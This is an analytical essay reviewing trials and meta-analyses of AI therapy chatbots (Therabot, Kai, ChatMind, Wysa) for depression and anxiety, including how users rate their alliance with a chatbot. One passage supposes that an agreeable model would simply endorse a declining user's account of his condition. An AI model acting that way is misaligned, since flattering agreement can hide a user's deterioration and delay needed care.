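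Support can also keep people from more effective help. *In the Absence of Effects* (Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring, 2019) found that 27% of 2,118 people in internet CBT showed no reliable change. The paper discusses an argument that this can itself count as harm if it prolongs someone's condition when another treatment would have worked. A patient whose course of CBT doesn't help can try something else when it ends, but chatbot support has no last session, so a depressed user who finds it pleasant may carry on for a year before seeing a doctor. Users who had no other help within reach would lose nothing by carrying on.

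Therapists try to prepare patients to manage without them. *Mostly harmless?* reports that, in clinical experience, therapy is more likely to do harm when patients rely too heavily on the therapist and lose the ability to solve problems by themselves. Strauss and colleagues found that few patients reported dependence, but those who did usually attributed it to the therapy. Therapy sessions are typically a week apart, so patients get practice at coping alone. An AI that answers within seconds removes that practice. Heavy users should therefore become less confident about making decisions alone, even if their symptoms stay the same, and the harm should be most visible when they lose access. In half of 51 studies of clients' experiences, clients were unhappy with how therapy had ended, and an app can shut down with much less warning than a therapist would give.

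**Poor fit** was the most common complaint in those studies, raised by clients in 34 of them. Some found therapy too rigid, and others wanted more guidance but got silence. AI may adapt better to a user's preferences, since they can ask a general assistant to be blunter or to stop giving advice. But users may not know what kind of help they need. Someone whose low mood comes from an underactive thyroid, or who is in the early stages of mania, needs a doctor, but nobody has assessed them. AI users should therefore complain about style less often than therapy clients do, but get the wrong kind of help more often.

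Therapists often fail to notice that a client is getting worse. *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale* cites research in which they missed nearly 80% of negative outcomes. Parry and colleagues recommend routine monitoring and cite evidence that therapists who get regular feedback on clients' progress have fewer treatment failures. According to *Help or harm?*, most self-help programs can't respond to a decline because they deliver the same material to everyone.

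A chatbot could easily outdo both by asking the nine PHQ-9 questions every fortnight, comparing the answers with earlier ones and suggesting that the user see a doctor if the total had risen by 6 points. Without such a check, it has only what the user chooses to type, and an agreeable model is likely to agree with his account of how he is doing. If he is getting worse, he may also use it more, which its developers could easily mistake for a sign that it is helping.

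## Whether trials show that AI support relieves symptoms

Only a trial with a control group can show whether a chatbot relieves symptoms, and few of the newer chatbots have had one. Only 16% of chatbot interventions that run on large language models have been rigorously tested for efficacy, according to a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues. The figure is widely quoted, and SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes it as a number that became a slogan. But the review counted studies published up to 2024, so the figure is a share of research papers, not of the products people use, and it predates the main trials of 2025 and 2026.

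The table compares four of those trials. Positive numbers mean scores fell further with the chatbot in the first column than with the alternative.

| Chatbot | Compared with | People in the trial | Length | Depression (PHQ-9 points) | Anxiety (GAD-7 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 210 | 4 weeks | 3.5 | Used another scale |
| Kai | Waiting list | 995 | 12 weeks | 2.0 | 2.2 |
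| Kai | Group therapy | Same trial | 12 weeks | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 147 | 3 weeks | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT | Questionnaires only | Same trial | 3 weeks | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | Same trial | 3 weeks | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wysa plus usual care | Usual care | 76 | 12 weeks | −0.3 | −1.3 |

### Therabot and Kai

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, uses a large language model to generate its replies. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 American adults to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. All had marked symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with the chatbot, as Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced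 depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*.

If scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the 3.5-point difference is an effect size of about 0.64. That is above the rough ceiling of 0.5 suggested by research on supportive therapy, and close to psychotherapy's average of 0.73 for depression. But Therabot was compared with a waiting list, which tends to make a treatment look more effective, and only a third of the depression trials behind that average used one. Therabot's users also knew they had the new chatbot, and novelty and hope could have produced some of the improvement over just four weeks.

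The largest of the four trials tested Kai, a therapy chatbot that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. Kai combines open-ended conversation with exercises from CBT, mindfulness and other approaches. Its software scans messages for signs of acute distress and forwards those it flags to licensed clinicians, who can contact the user. The researchers assigned distressed Israeli students to Kai, to group therapy led by a psychologist, or to a waiting list.

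Two 2026 papers by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues almost certainly describe the same trial. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in April, reports 995 participants, while *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, published in July, reports 977. The results differ only slightly. Compared with the waiting list, Kai lowered depression scores by 2.0 points in the April paper and 1.9 in the July paper. A meta-analysis that treated the papers as separate trials would count nearly a thousand students twice.

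In the July paper, remission rates differed widely among students who began with an anxiety score of 10 or more. After twelve weeks, 56.5% of Kai users (52 of 92) scored below 10, compared with 10.4% of students in group therapy (10 of 96) and 7.3% of those on the waiting list (8 of 110).

The average scores are less impressive. Kai users' anxiety fell by only 0.9 points, from 7.2 to 6.3. In each of the other two groups it rose by about 1.2 points, so more than half of the gap is due to the students without Kai getting worse. Control groups usually improve, but these students may have got worse because of Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, which, judging by the trial's dates, fell within everyone's twelve weeks.

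The war may also have disrupted the weekly group meetings, while Kai stayed available on students' phones. The groups were also large, with about 20 students sharing a 90-minute session, or four and a half minutes each. Whatever the reason, group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did, so Kai's better result doesn't show that it matches good human treatment. Group therapy did relieve depression, and Kai's advantage there was only 0.65 points, which did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that Shoshani and colleagues applied.

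An earlier trial compared the chatbot Woebot with a CBT group run by clinicians. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that Woebot was "noninferior" for depression after four weeks, which normally means it was not worse than the group by more than a margin set in advance. But the review found no effect size or significance test for the comparison, so the result deserves little weight. Because the trial used group therapy, it also can't show how a chatbot would compare with weekly one-on-one therapy.

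Kai had no effect on trauma symptoms. Only 13% of the students scored above the threshold for those symptoms at the start, which left little to improve, and Kai's exercises mainly dealt with stress, worry and low mood.

Three months after the program ended, 36% of the students no longer answered the questionnaires. Kai users who still answered scored 1.8 points better on depression than students on the waiting list who did. If the Kai users who stopped answering were doing no better than students on the waiting list, the overall difference would shrink to about 1.2 points (0.65 × 1.8). The gap in remission from depression had also narrowed, to 51% against 37%, and could be due to chance. The gap in remission from anxiety was still large, at 51% against 15%.

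The researchers registered the trial a month after they began collecting data. This is a minor fault, because no participant could have finished the twelve weeks by then, so the researchers could not have chosen outcomes to suit the final results.

Lonelier students benefited more. Kai lowered anxiety by 2.9 points among very lonely students and by 1.1 points among the least lonely. The very lonely also used it more, for 124 minutes a week compared with 61. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that the extra use explains the extra benefit, but they didn't assign students to different amounts of use, so students may have kept talking to Kai because they were already feeling better.

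### ChatMind against ChatGPT

Most people who turn to AI for emotional support use a general assistant, so the most useful comparison for them comes from a small pilot trial. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with ChatMind, a chatbot for solution-focused brief therapy. Therapists who use this approach spend little time on the causes of a problem and help the client choose a small step towards what they want. ChatMind asks about the user's problem and hopes, then guides them to such a step.

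The researchers asked one group to complete nine ChatMind sessions in three weeks. A second group had nine conversations with ChatGPT, each at least ten minutes long, about whatever was bothering them. A third group only filled in questionnaires and were told not to use a chatbot for psychological help.

Both chatbots lowered PHQ-9 scores by about two and a half points more than questionnaires alone, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two chatbots was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 in ChatGPT's favour to 0.46 in ChatMind's. Patients would notice a difference as large as either end of that interval, so the trial can't show that the chatbots are equally good. It had too few participants to have much chance of showing this, because the researchers had planned it to detect only a very large effect.

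Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, wellbeing, or scores on a second depression questionnaire, which also covers how much depression interferes with daily life. We would expect a robust benefit to appear on both depression questionnaires.

Dropout is a serious problem in this trial, and the paper reports it inconsistently. In the text, 36% of the ChatMind group did not complete the final survey, but a table lists 66% as dropouts. People with a positive attitude to AI were more likely to stay, so they are overrepresented in the final survey. Kuta and colleagues also recruited some participants through a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

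In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group. ChatMind users had to enter a promotional code to get in, and some may have found its structured sessions repetitive. A therapy chatbot that works slightly better per session could easily do less good overall if people stop using it.

The ChatGPT group used ChatGPT somewhat differently from most people, though. The researchers told participants to talk to it as if it were an AI therapy chatbot, three times a week, and sent them regular reminders. Someone who complains to ChatGPT about their boss while drafting an email follows much less of a routine.

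### A chatbot on top of therapy, and a chatbot for a year

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the therapy chatbot Wysa, run in 2022 and 2023 with patients waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service in London. The version tested drew on a library of prewritten content. Two-thirds of the participants were given Wysa, and the rest were given nothing extra.

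In a trial of the chatbot Wysa, PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 2.6 points over twelve weeks both with and without it. Anxiety fell slightly more without Wysa, though that could be chance. Patients in both groups also had nearly six sessions of NHS therapy on average during that time, so the trial mostly tested whether a chatbot adds anything for someone already seeing a therapist, not whether it works better than waiting. The therapy may have left few symptoms for Wysa to relieve.

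The researchers planned to recruit 480 patients. They invited 625, randomised 76 and followed up 46, only 16 of whom were in the control group. The confidence interval for depression runs from 2.8 points better with Wysa to 3.4 points worse, which excludes a benefit as large as Therabot's 3.5 points but not one as large as Kai's 2. One author was affiliated with Wysa, which makes a disappointing result slightly more believable.

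A longer trial tested a generative chatbot, a newer kind that composes its own replies. Giving new and expectant mothers access to it also did not reduce depression or anxiety over a year, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*. About one in eight women has depressive symptoms around the time of birth, as Shroff (2026) notes in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*. A chatbot offered to mothers in general would therefore mostly reach women with few symptoms to relieve. Some women given access may also rarely use the chatbot, which would limit any benefit.

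That result may be a better guide than Therabot's to what happens when a health service gives everyone a chatbot. Therabot's users had marked symptoms and had volunteered for a four-week trial, so they had room to improve and a reason to keep using the chatbot.

### What the pooled results show

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) combined 39 trials published between January 2017 and October 2025, with more than 7,000 participants. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.31 standard deviations more than control conditions did, or about 1.7 points on the PHQ-9, and anxiety by 0.28 standard deviations more. Most of these chatbots were an older type that selects prewritten replies, and only eight trials used a purely generative one.

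A meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, is less encouraging. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, reports its effect sizes as 0.21 for depression, or about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9, and 0.14 for anxiety, though the anxiety effect could be due to chance. Generative chatbots seemed more empathic than rule-based ones and held users' attention better, but the trials don't show that either advantage led to more relief.

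Other meta-analyses add to the range of results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers chatbots that deliver CBT. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pools 11 trials for depression. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* reviews earlier reviews, one of which combined 18 trials from 2016 to 2024.

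| Analysis | Trials | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 39, all types of chatbot | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Generative AI, in Yesil | 20 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | 10 for depression, 8 for anxiety | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
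| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not pooled |
| Earlier review, in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | 18 | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |

All the estimates for depression favour chatbots, but all are below psychotherapy's 0.73. The estimates for anxiety depend heavily on which trials are included. One analysis found that CBT chatbots had almost no effect on anxiety, whereas Gong and colleagues, who also pooled trials of CBT chatbots, found an effect of 0.26.

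### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation comes from who took part. In 15 of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues found, the participants had no particular mental health problem, and chatbots relieved depression less in those trials than in trials of people with symptoms. Several of the chatbots weren't meant to treat depression or anxiety. One taught women about fertility, another helped people to manage diabetes, and a third coached people with Parkinson's disease in smiling and speaking. Including such trials is reasonable for measuring how chatbots in general affect mood, but they lower the average, which makes it a less accurate guide to whether a therapy chatbot helps a depressed person.

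The control group matters at least as much. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* separates the two main kinds of comparison in trials with university students. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 and anxiety by 0.44 compared with little or no help. They had no reliable advantage for either when compared with another conversational program. The second result has a very wide confidence interval and rests on only two trials, which compared MYLO, a program that asks questions to help people think through a problem, with a version of Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

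A pooled average can hide this difference. Suppose a chatbot beats a waiting list by 0.41 and does no better than other conversation programs. A meta-analysis with equal numbers of each comparison would report an effect of about 0.2. Readers might conclude that the chatbot helps a little, when it helps moderately compared with a waiting list and no more than the other programs. The 18 trials in the earlier review used nine kinds of control, including waiting lists, self-help books, virtual reality therapy and daily emotion ratings.

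The evidence that generative chatbots help also depends on the choice of statistical method. When trials disagree, researchers must estimate how much the true effect varies between settings, and they can't do this precisely with few trials. The usual method ignores that uncertainty. A stricter one, the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, allows for it and usually gives a wider confidence interval. For generative AI's effect on depression, the interval was 0.02 to 0.41 with the usual method and −0.04 to 0.46 with the stricter one, which includes zero. The average effect of generative chatbots is probably still positive.

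The average effect is also a poor guide to how well another chatbot would work. For the 11 trials on depression, researchers calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable setting would probably fall. It ran from 1.50 in the chatbot's favour to 0.58 against it. A two-week Woebot trial from 2017, with 70 young adults, accounted for much of the variation between trials. When it was excluded, the share of variation that chance can't explain fell from 87% to 60%.

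Early results in a new field often shrink as larger trials arrive, partly because small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Chatbots may be following this pattern. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li and colleagues, 2023) put the effect on depression at 0.64, twice the newer estimate from Sohn and colleagues. But the newer analysis covers different programs and people, so we can't attribute the whole drop to better evidence.

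Poor trial quality makes all these numbers less certain. Of the 20 generative AI trials, 14 had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Self-rated symptoms and dropout, the usual weaknesses of therapy trials, would both tend to exaggerate the benefit.

Few trials of generative AI followed people for more than three months. Use tends to fall over time. Among Kai's users, 83% were still active in week 4, but only 61% in week 12. A benefit that depends on regular use will fade as use falls, and a four-week trial ends before that happens. Waiting lists make later effects even harder to measure, because once the people on the list get the chatbot, researchers have no comparison group left. The Kai researchers avoided this by not giving the waiting-list group the chatbot until after the three-month follow-up.

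The trials also lag behind the technology. Kuta and colleagues collected their data with GPT-4o in late 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it. These might ask better questions and choose more suitable exercises. But we shouldn't assume that more fluent conversation brings more relief. Generative chatbots already write far better than the earlier scripted programs, yet the pooled effect of generative chatbots on depression is no larger.

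### What the pattern means for the four views

The estimates of 0.21 and 0.31 for depression fall on either side of 0.27, the average benefit of self-guided internet CBT, which users complete without talking to anyone. Conversation with a chatbot may therefore add little to the benefit of a good self-help course. The comparison is loose, because many chatbot users had few symptoms and would have gained little from a course either. However, Woebot beat a self-help e-book by 0.44 in that two-week trial from 2017.

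On balance, the trials favour a modest version of the common-factors view, in which software supplies some of the ingredients that therapies share and produces part of their benefit. On that view, a general assistant should do about as well as a purpose-built chatbot if it gives people a believable explanation and a healthy next step. ChatGPT and ChatMind had similar results, and MYLO did not outperform ELIZA. Both findings fit that prediction, but the trials could easily have missed a real difference. The more hopeful version, in which software produces nearly all the benefit of a supportive therapist, would require an effect of around 0.5. Therabot reached that level against a waiting list, but the pooled effect across trials is well below it.

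These results fit less well with the view that therapy works through its specific techniques. That view predicted larger benefits for anxiety than for depression, but most of the pooled estimates are larger for depression. Kai is an exception, with effect sizes of about 0.43 for anxiety and 0.37 for depression compared with a waiting list. However, the methods listed for anxiety are mainly breathing, relaxation and mindfulness rather than exposure, the technique with the best case for working by itself.

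Defenders of technique can fairly reply that nobody has properly tested their view. Most trials used the GAD-7, which has no questions about avoidance. A man who learned to use lifts again might feel just as nervous in general, so his score would hardly change. As with internet courses, the average effect of a chatbot also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from technique and how much from hope.

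These trials can't show whether support works better when another person is involved. On average, chatbots relieve depression less than therapists do, which is what we would expect if human involvement helped. But we would expect the same result if chatbots provided less accountability or chose exercises less well, or if their users had milder symptoms. Kai's better results than group therapy are only weak evidence against the stronger claim that software can never match human help, because the groups did so poorly on anxiety.

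The trials are weakest as a test of whether unsupervised support harms some users, because an average can hide a few people who got much worse. Some participants also had safeguards that most people who talk to a general assistant lack. Therapists were treating the patients in the Wysa trial, and clinicians could step in when a Kai user seemed to be in danger.

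## Whether the alliance causes improvement, and whether a bond with a chatbot counts

The makers of Woebot and Wysa have reported that users form a bond with their chatbots, often within days. That is encouraging if a good alliance causes improvement, but the alliance could instead result from improvement. Users' answers about a program also may not measure the same thing as clients' answers about a therapist.

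### Which comes first

In studies of face-to-face therapy, the strength of the alliance correlates at about .28 with how well clients are doing at the end. Improvement could be causing the stronger alliance. If a man's depression lifts in the third week because his back pain has gone, he might credit his therapist and rate the alliance highly, although the alliance had nothing to do with his recovery. The traits that help people form good alliances could also help them recover. A woman who trusts people easily will probably get on with her therapist, but she may also have friends to lean on and might have recovered without therapy.

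Researchers can test both explanations by asking clients about the alliance and their symptoms at every session, then checking whether symptoms tend to fall after a session in which the client rated the alliance higher than usual. Comparing each client with their own average controls for how trusting they are, because that stays the same from week to week.

Flückiger and colleagues pooled data of this kind in 2020. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* (Lindqvist Bagge, Holmqvist and colleagues, 2024) reports that the influence seemed to run both ways over the first seven sessions, with a better alliance predicting fewer symptoms and vice versa. Some of the correlation of .28 therefore probably comes from clients who like their therapist more because they feel better. The method also can't rule out causes that change from week to week. For example, making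 up with his brother might lead a client to rate his therapist more highly one week and feel less depressed the next.

Comparing therapists also helps test whether the alliance causes improvement. Lindqvist Bagge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a therapist's average alliance predicted outcomes better than differences in alliance among that therapist's clients did. If the correlation came mainly from easy-going clients, it should be just as visible within each therapist's caseload, since every caseload has both easy-going and difficult clients. The finding suggests that some therapists do something that helps most of their clients. It doesn't show that the alliance is what helps, because a therapist who forms good relationships may also be better at choosing tasks.

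A chatbot is like one therapist with a huge caseload. If the pattern seen among therapists also holds for chatbots, we would learn most by testing whether users do better with chatbots that have a stronger average alliance. Most research on the digital alliance instead compares users of the same program.

### An analysis of 308 people with early psychosis

*Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful* (Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) is the most ambitious attempt to show that the alliance causes improvement. It used data from a British trial that had randomly assigned 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis to CBT, supportive counselling or neither. All three groups also had routine care, which for most people meant a hospital stay and antipsychotic medication.

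Eighteen months later, psychiatrists who didn't know which treatment each patient had received rated everyone's symptoms on the PANSS, which runs from 30 to 210, with higher scores being worse. Patients who had either therapy scored about 6 points lower than those who had only routine care, and the two therapies did about equally well. Patients had also rated the alliance from 0 to 7 at the fourth session.

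Comparing patients with good and bad alliances can't establish whether the alliance causes improvement, because a very suspicious patient may distrust his therapist and also recover slowly whatever the therapist does. To get around this, Goldsmith and colleagues used instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by changing what researchers want to study, here the amount of therapy or the quality of the alliance.

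Random assignment is a good instrument for the amount of therapy, because chance alone decides who gets any. But it can't separate the effect of the sessions from that of the alliance, since everyone assigned to therapy gets both. Goldsmith and colleagues therefore combined random assignment with four facts about each patient before therapy: symptom severity, how long the psychosis had gone untreated, years of education, and treatment centre.

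Suppose, for example, that among people who had only routine care, those with more education ended up 5 points better than the rest. Among people assigned to therapy, the gap was 9 points. Education's ordinary effect on recovery accounts for 5 of those 9 points, so the other 4 must have something to do with therapy. If the more educated patients attended as many sessions as the others but had better alliances, the analysis would attribute the 4 points to the alliance. The real analysis used all four facts at once.

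It also allowed the effect of a session to depend on the alliance. At the best possible alliance, each extra session lowered the final PANSS score by 2.91 points. At the worst, each extra session raised it by 7.74 points, so therapy made those patients worse.

We can use these two figures to calculate the alliance rating at which a session neither helps nor harms. The effect changes by 10.65 points over the seven points of the alliance scale, or about 1.52 per point. Dividing 7.74 by 1.52 gives a break-even rating of about 5.1. A patient who rated the alliance at 6 would improve by about 1.4 points per session, and one who rated it at 4 would get worse by about 1.7. This calculation assumes that each additional point of alliance changes the effect by the same amount.

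If it is right, patients can rate the alliance above the middle of the scale and still be worse off for continuing. But the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a session's effect runs from 0.90 to 4.91 points of improvement at the best alliance, and from 1.03 to 14.45 points of harm at the worst. Combining the extremes of these intervals would put the break-even point between 1.2 and 6.6, although this exaggerates the uncertainty. Therapy helped on average, so in this model the typical alliance must have been above the break-even point of 5.1. Few patients can have been near 0, so the estimate of 7.74 points of harm there is probably mostly an extrapolation.

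Another weakness is that 45% of the alliance ratings in the therapy groups were missing. Goldsmith and colleagues used a method that can handle incomplete records, and they say their findings didn't depend much on that choice. But the method assumes that the available data can account for why ratings are missing, and patients who disliked their therapist may have been the most likely to leave the form blank or stop coming.

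The analysis also assumes that education, severity and the other two facts change the benefit of therapy only through attendance and the alliance. This is hard to fully believe, since people with more education may find CBT exercises easier, and one centre may have had more skilful therapists. Patients weren't randomly assigned to therapists, so the analysis couldn't account for differences between therapists, and it treated all variation in the alliance as coming from the patients.

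The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Goldsmith and colleagues point to an earlier trial of therapy to prevent relapse in psychosis, in which full therapy helped but therapy that never got beyond engagement and assessment did not. Persisting with therapy seemed to worsen symptoms in that trial's poorly engaged patients. Nobody knows whether this applies to lonely or mildly depressed people, or to software. If it did, total hours of use would be a poor measure of a chatbot's benefit, because the same hours could help one user and harm another.

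### What users say about chatbots

The usual questionnaire in this research is a short version of the Working Alliance Inventory, which covers goals, tasks and the bond. Answers are averaged on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) found an average bond score of 3.84 among 36,070 Woebot users, similar to published scores for face-to-face therapy. Woebot asked the questions itself, and all the researchers worked for the company that made it.

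Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 people with signs of anxiety or depression within five days of installing Wysa. The average alliance score was 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. According to C4TBH's *Evaluating the therapeutic alliance with a free text CBT conversational agent Wysa*, a score of 3.45 or more counts as a high alliance. The average rose over the next three days, but only 226 people answered again, and people who had stopped liking Wysa were probably less likely to respond. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes Wysa.

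These results are old and come from much simpler programs. If users reported a "high" alliance after less than a week with a program that relied on prewritten content, either people bond very easily or high scores are easy to get on the questionnaire.

Newer chatbots also get good ratings. Therabot's users reported an alliance similar to that with a human therapist, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that students rated Kai as warm and professional as the psychologists who led the therapy groups. But the groups were so large that the psychologists had little chance to get to know anyone. Dolan also notes that the trial's lead author, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai.

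*Anna vs. Judith* (2026) compared two AI-delivered treatments for social anxiety, one psychodynamic and one based on CBT. On a scale from 0 to 30, users rated the alliance at about 22 in the first week and 25 in the fourth, with no difference between the treatments. The lack of difference fits the common-factors view, but a questionnaire too insensitive to detect differences between programs would produce the same result.

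There is some evidence that people can form an alliance with a chatbot. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people rated their alliance with a chatbot 0.83 standard deviations higher than others rated theirs with a self-help book. One would expect a chatbot to score higher than a book.

### Whether the ratings predict improvement

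In the Kai trial, students who rated the chatbot as warmer, more empathic and more professional also used it more and improved more. Published summaries differ on whether the alliance was directly linked to improvement. The abstract by Shoshani and colleagues gives a direct association of −0.58 between alliance and improvement, where a negative number means fewer symptoms. But ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives −0.58 as the association between engagement and improvement, and reports that the alliance was linked to improvement only indirectly, through engagement, at −0.18.

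The arithmetic supports ReachMD's version. Alliance was associated with engagement at 0.31, and 0.31 times −0.58 is −0.18. On this reading, a student whose alliance rating was one standard deviation above average improved by about 0.18 standard deviations more because she used Kai more. That is about a third of the effect a reader of the abstract would assume.

Even this smaller figure holds only if engagement caused the improvement. In their July paper, Shoshani and colleagues found that students who sent more messages had less anxiety and depression at the end, after adjusting for their symptoms at the start. But as with the lonelier students, they may have used Kai more because they felt better.

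*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a more direct test, a randomised trial comparing an AI support tool with digital CBT workbooks over six weeks. People engaged more with the AI tool but didn't improve more. Within the AI group, though, those who used its personalised features more reported less anxiety. If the researchers had looked only at that group, as in the Kai analysis, they might have concluded that more engagement brought more relief.

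Evidence from other apps is mixed. *Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Fully Automated Mental Health Smartphone Apps* (2022) found only two studies that had checked whether alliance ratings predicted results. In a study of a meditation app, ratings from the third and fourth weeks weakly predicted later distress, but ratings from the first two weeks did not. In the other study, of a program called myCompass, the alliance was related to how much people used the program but not to how much they improved.

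The link between alliance and outcome can also be weak when the therapist is human. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) pooled 34 samples with 4,862 people who had therapy by phone or video. The correlation was .15, or about 2% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 8% for face-to-face therapy. The correlation was stronger when researchers measured the alliance late in treatment, after some clients had already improved, as we would expect if improvement raises alliance ratings.

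The table compares these results. A positive number means people with a better alliance did better. The figures come from different kinds of analysis, so small differences between them mean little.

| Type of support | Evidence | Link with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face therapy | Meta-analysis | .28 |
| Therapy by phone or video | 34 samples | .15 |
| Kai | 336 students | .18, through engagement |
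| Meditation app | One trial | None in weeks 1 and 2; .17 and .13 in weeks 3 and 4 |
| myCompass | 90 people | None found |
| Internet CBT with written feedback from a person or AI | 86 people | .07 |

The last row comes from Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. They assigned 263 adults in Sweden to six groups. Four groups took a nine-week course and got written feedback about once a week, either from a human therapist or from an AI model. A psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent and changed none. Half of the people receiving each kind of feedback were told truthfully who wrote it, and half were told the opposite. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was on a waiting list.

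Before treatment, 74% of people thought human feedback would be more credible than AI feedback. Neither who wrote the feedback nor who people believed wrote it made a detectable difference to the alliance or to social anxiety. Symptoms were 1.15 points worse with AI feedback on a 68-point scale, but the interval runs from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. The trial was planned for 480 people but stopped early, so it couldn't establish that AI feedback was as good as human feedback.

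This is a better test of belief than the single-message experiments described earlier, because it followed people through treatment. But it doesn't refute the view that people need a human listener. Those told that a human had written their feedback weren't convinced, giving an average rating of 46.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). And a psychologist did read all the AI feedback.

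Hlynsson and colleagues found that a better alliance predicted slightly lower social anxiety a few weeks later, but lower anxiety didn't predict a better alliance. We would expect this pattern if the alliance helped, but an extra 10 points on the 30-point alliance scale predicted a drop of only about 1 point in social anxiety. They also say the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

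People who got no feedback did about as well as those who did, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the alliance causes improvement. Only 20 of the 44 people in the no-feedback group completed the final questionnaire, so the study could have missed a real benefit from feedback. But if the lessons produced most of the improvement, that would explain why it mattered so little who wrote the feedback. People may even have been rating the whole course when they answered the questions about the alliance.

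### What a high score means

The Digital Working Alliance Inventory has six items, two from each part of the Working Alliance Inventory, with "app" in place of "therapist". *Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Fully Automated Mental Health Smartphone Apps* criticises its developers for apparently skipping the usual steps of building and testing a scale. The developers of another questionnaire, the Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure, interviewed users and mental health staff, then replaced "therapist" and also added, dropped and rewrote items.

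Replacing "therapist" with "app" in an alliance questionnaire works better for some questions than others. A user can sensibly say whether an app's exercises suit her goals. If she agrees that she and the app respect each other, her meaning is less clear. She might believe that the app has an opinion of her, mean only that it was polite, or be playing along as if it were a person. Her score would be the same in each case, but only in the first would she be describing what Bordin meant by a bond.

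Interviews suggest that many users who report a bond with a chatbot don't mean it literally. In one study, 13 people who had used unguided digital programs generally rejected the idea that they had a bond or relationship with the programs. That is hard to reconcile with Woebot's average bond score of 3.84, although most of those programs were probably less conversational. The short questionnaire used with Woebot and Wysa also contains only positively worded statements, so people who tend to agree with any statement will appear to have an excellent alliance.

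*Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* assessed whether the AI understood people's concerns, whether the conversation felt collaborative, and whether it created a sense of shared purpose and emotional support. A pleasant conversation could score highly on all of these even if the user and the program never agreed on what to do.

In a study described earlier, people with and without a clinician's support understood the alliance questions the same way. Researchers test this by checking whether answers to the questions correlate in the same pattern in both groups. The test is useful, but it can't show that a polite program is the same thing as a caring therapist.

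The questionnaires may also be poor at distinguishing between kinds of help. Wehmann, Köhnen and colleagues (2020), in *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression*, found no important differences in overall alliance ratings between face-to-face therapy, phone calls, emails and internet programs. They took this as a sign that a good alliance is possible in all of them. People may instead be judging each kind of help against what they expect from it. A user who expects little from a program may give it 4 out of 5 for remembering that she has a sister, but expect much more from a therapist for the same score.

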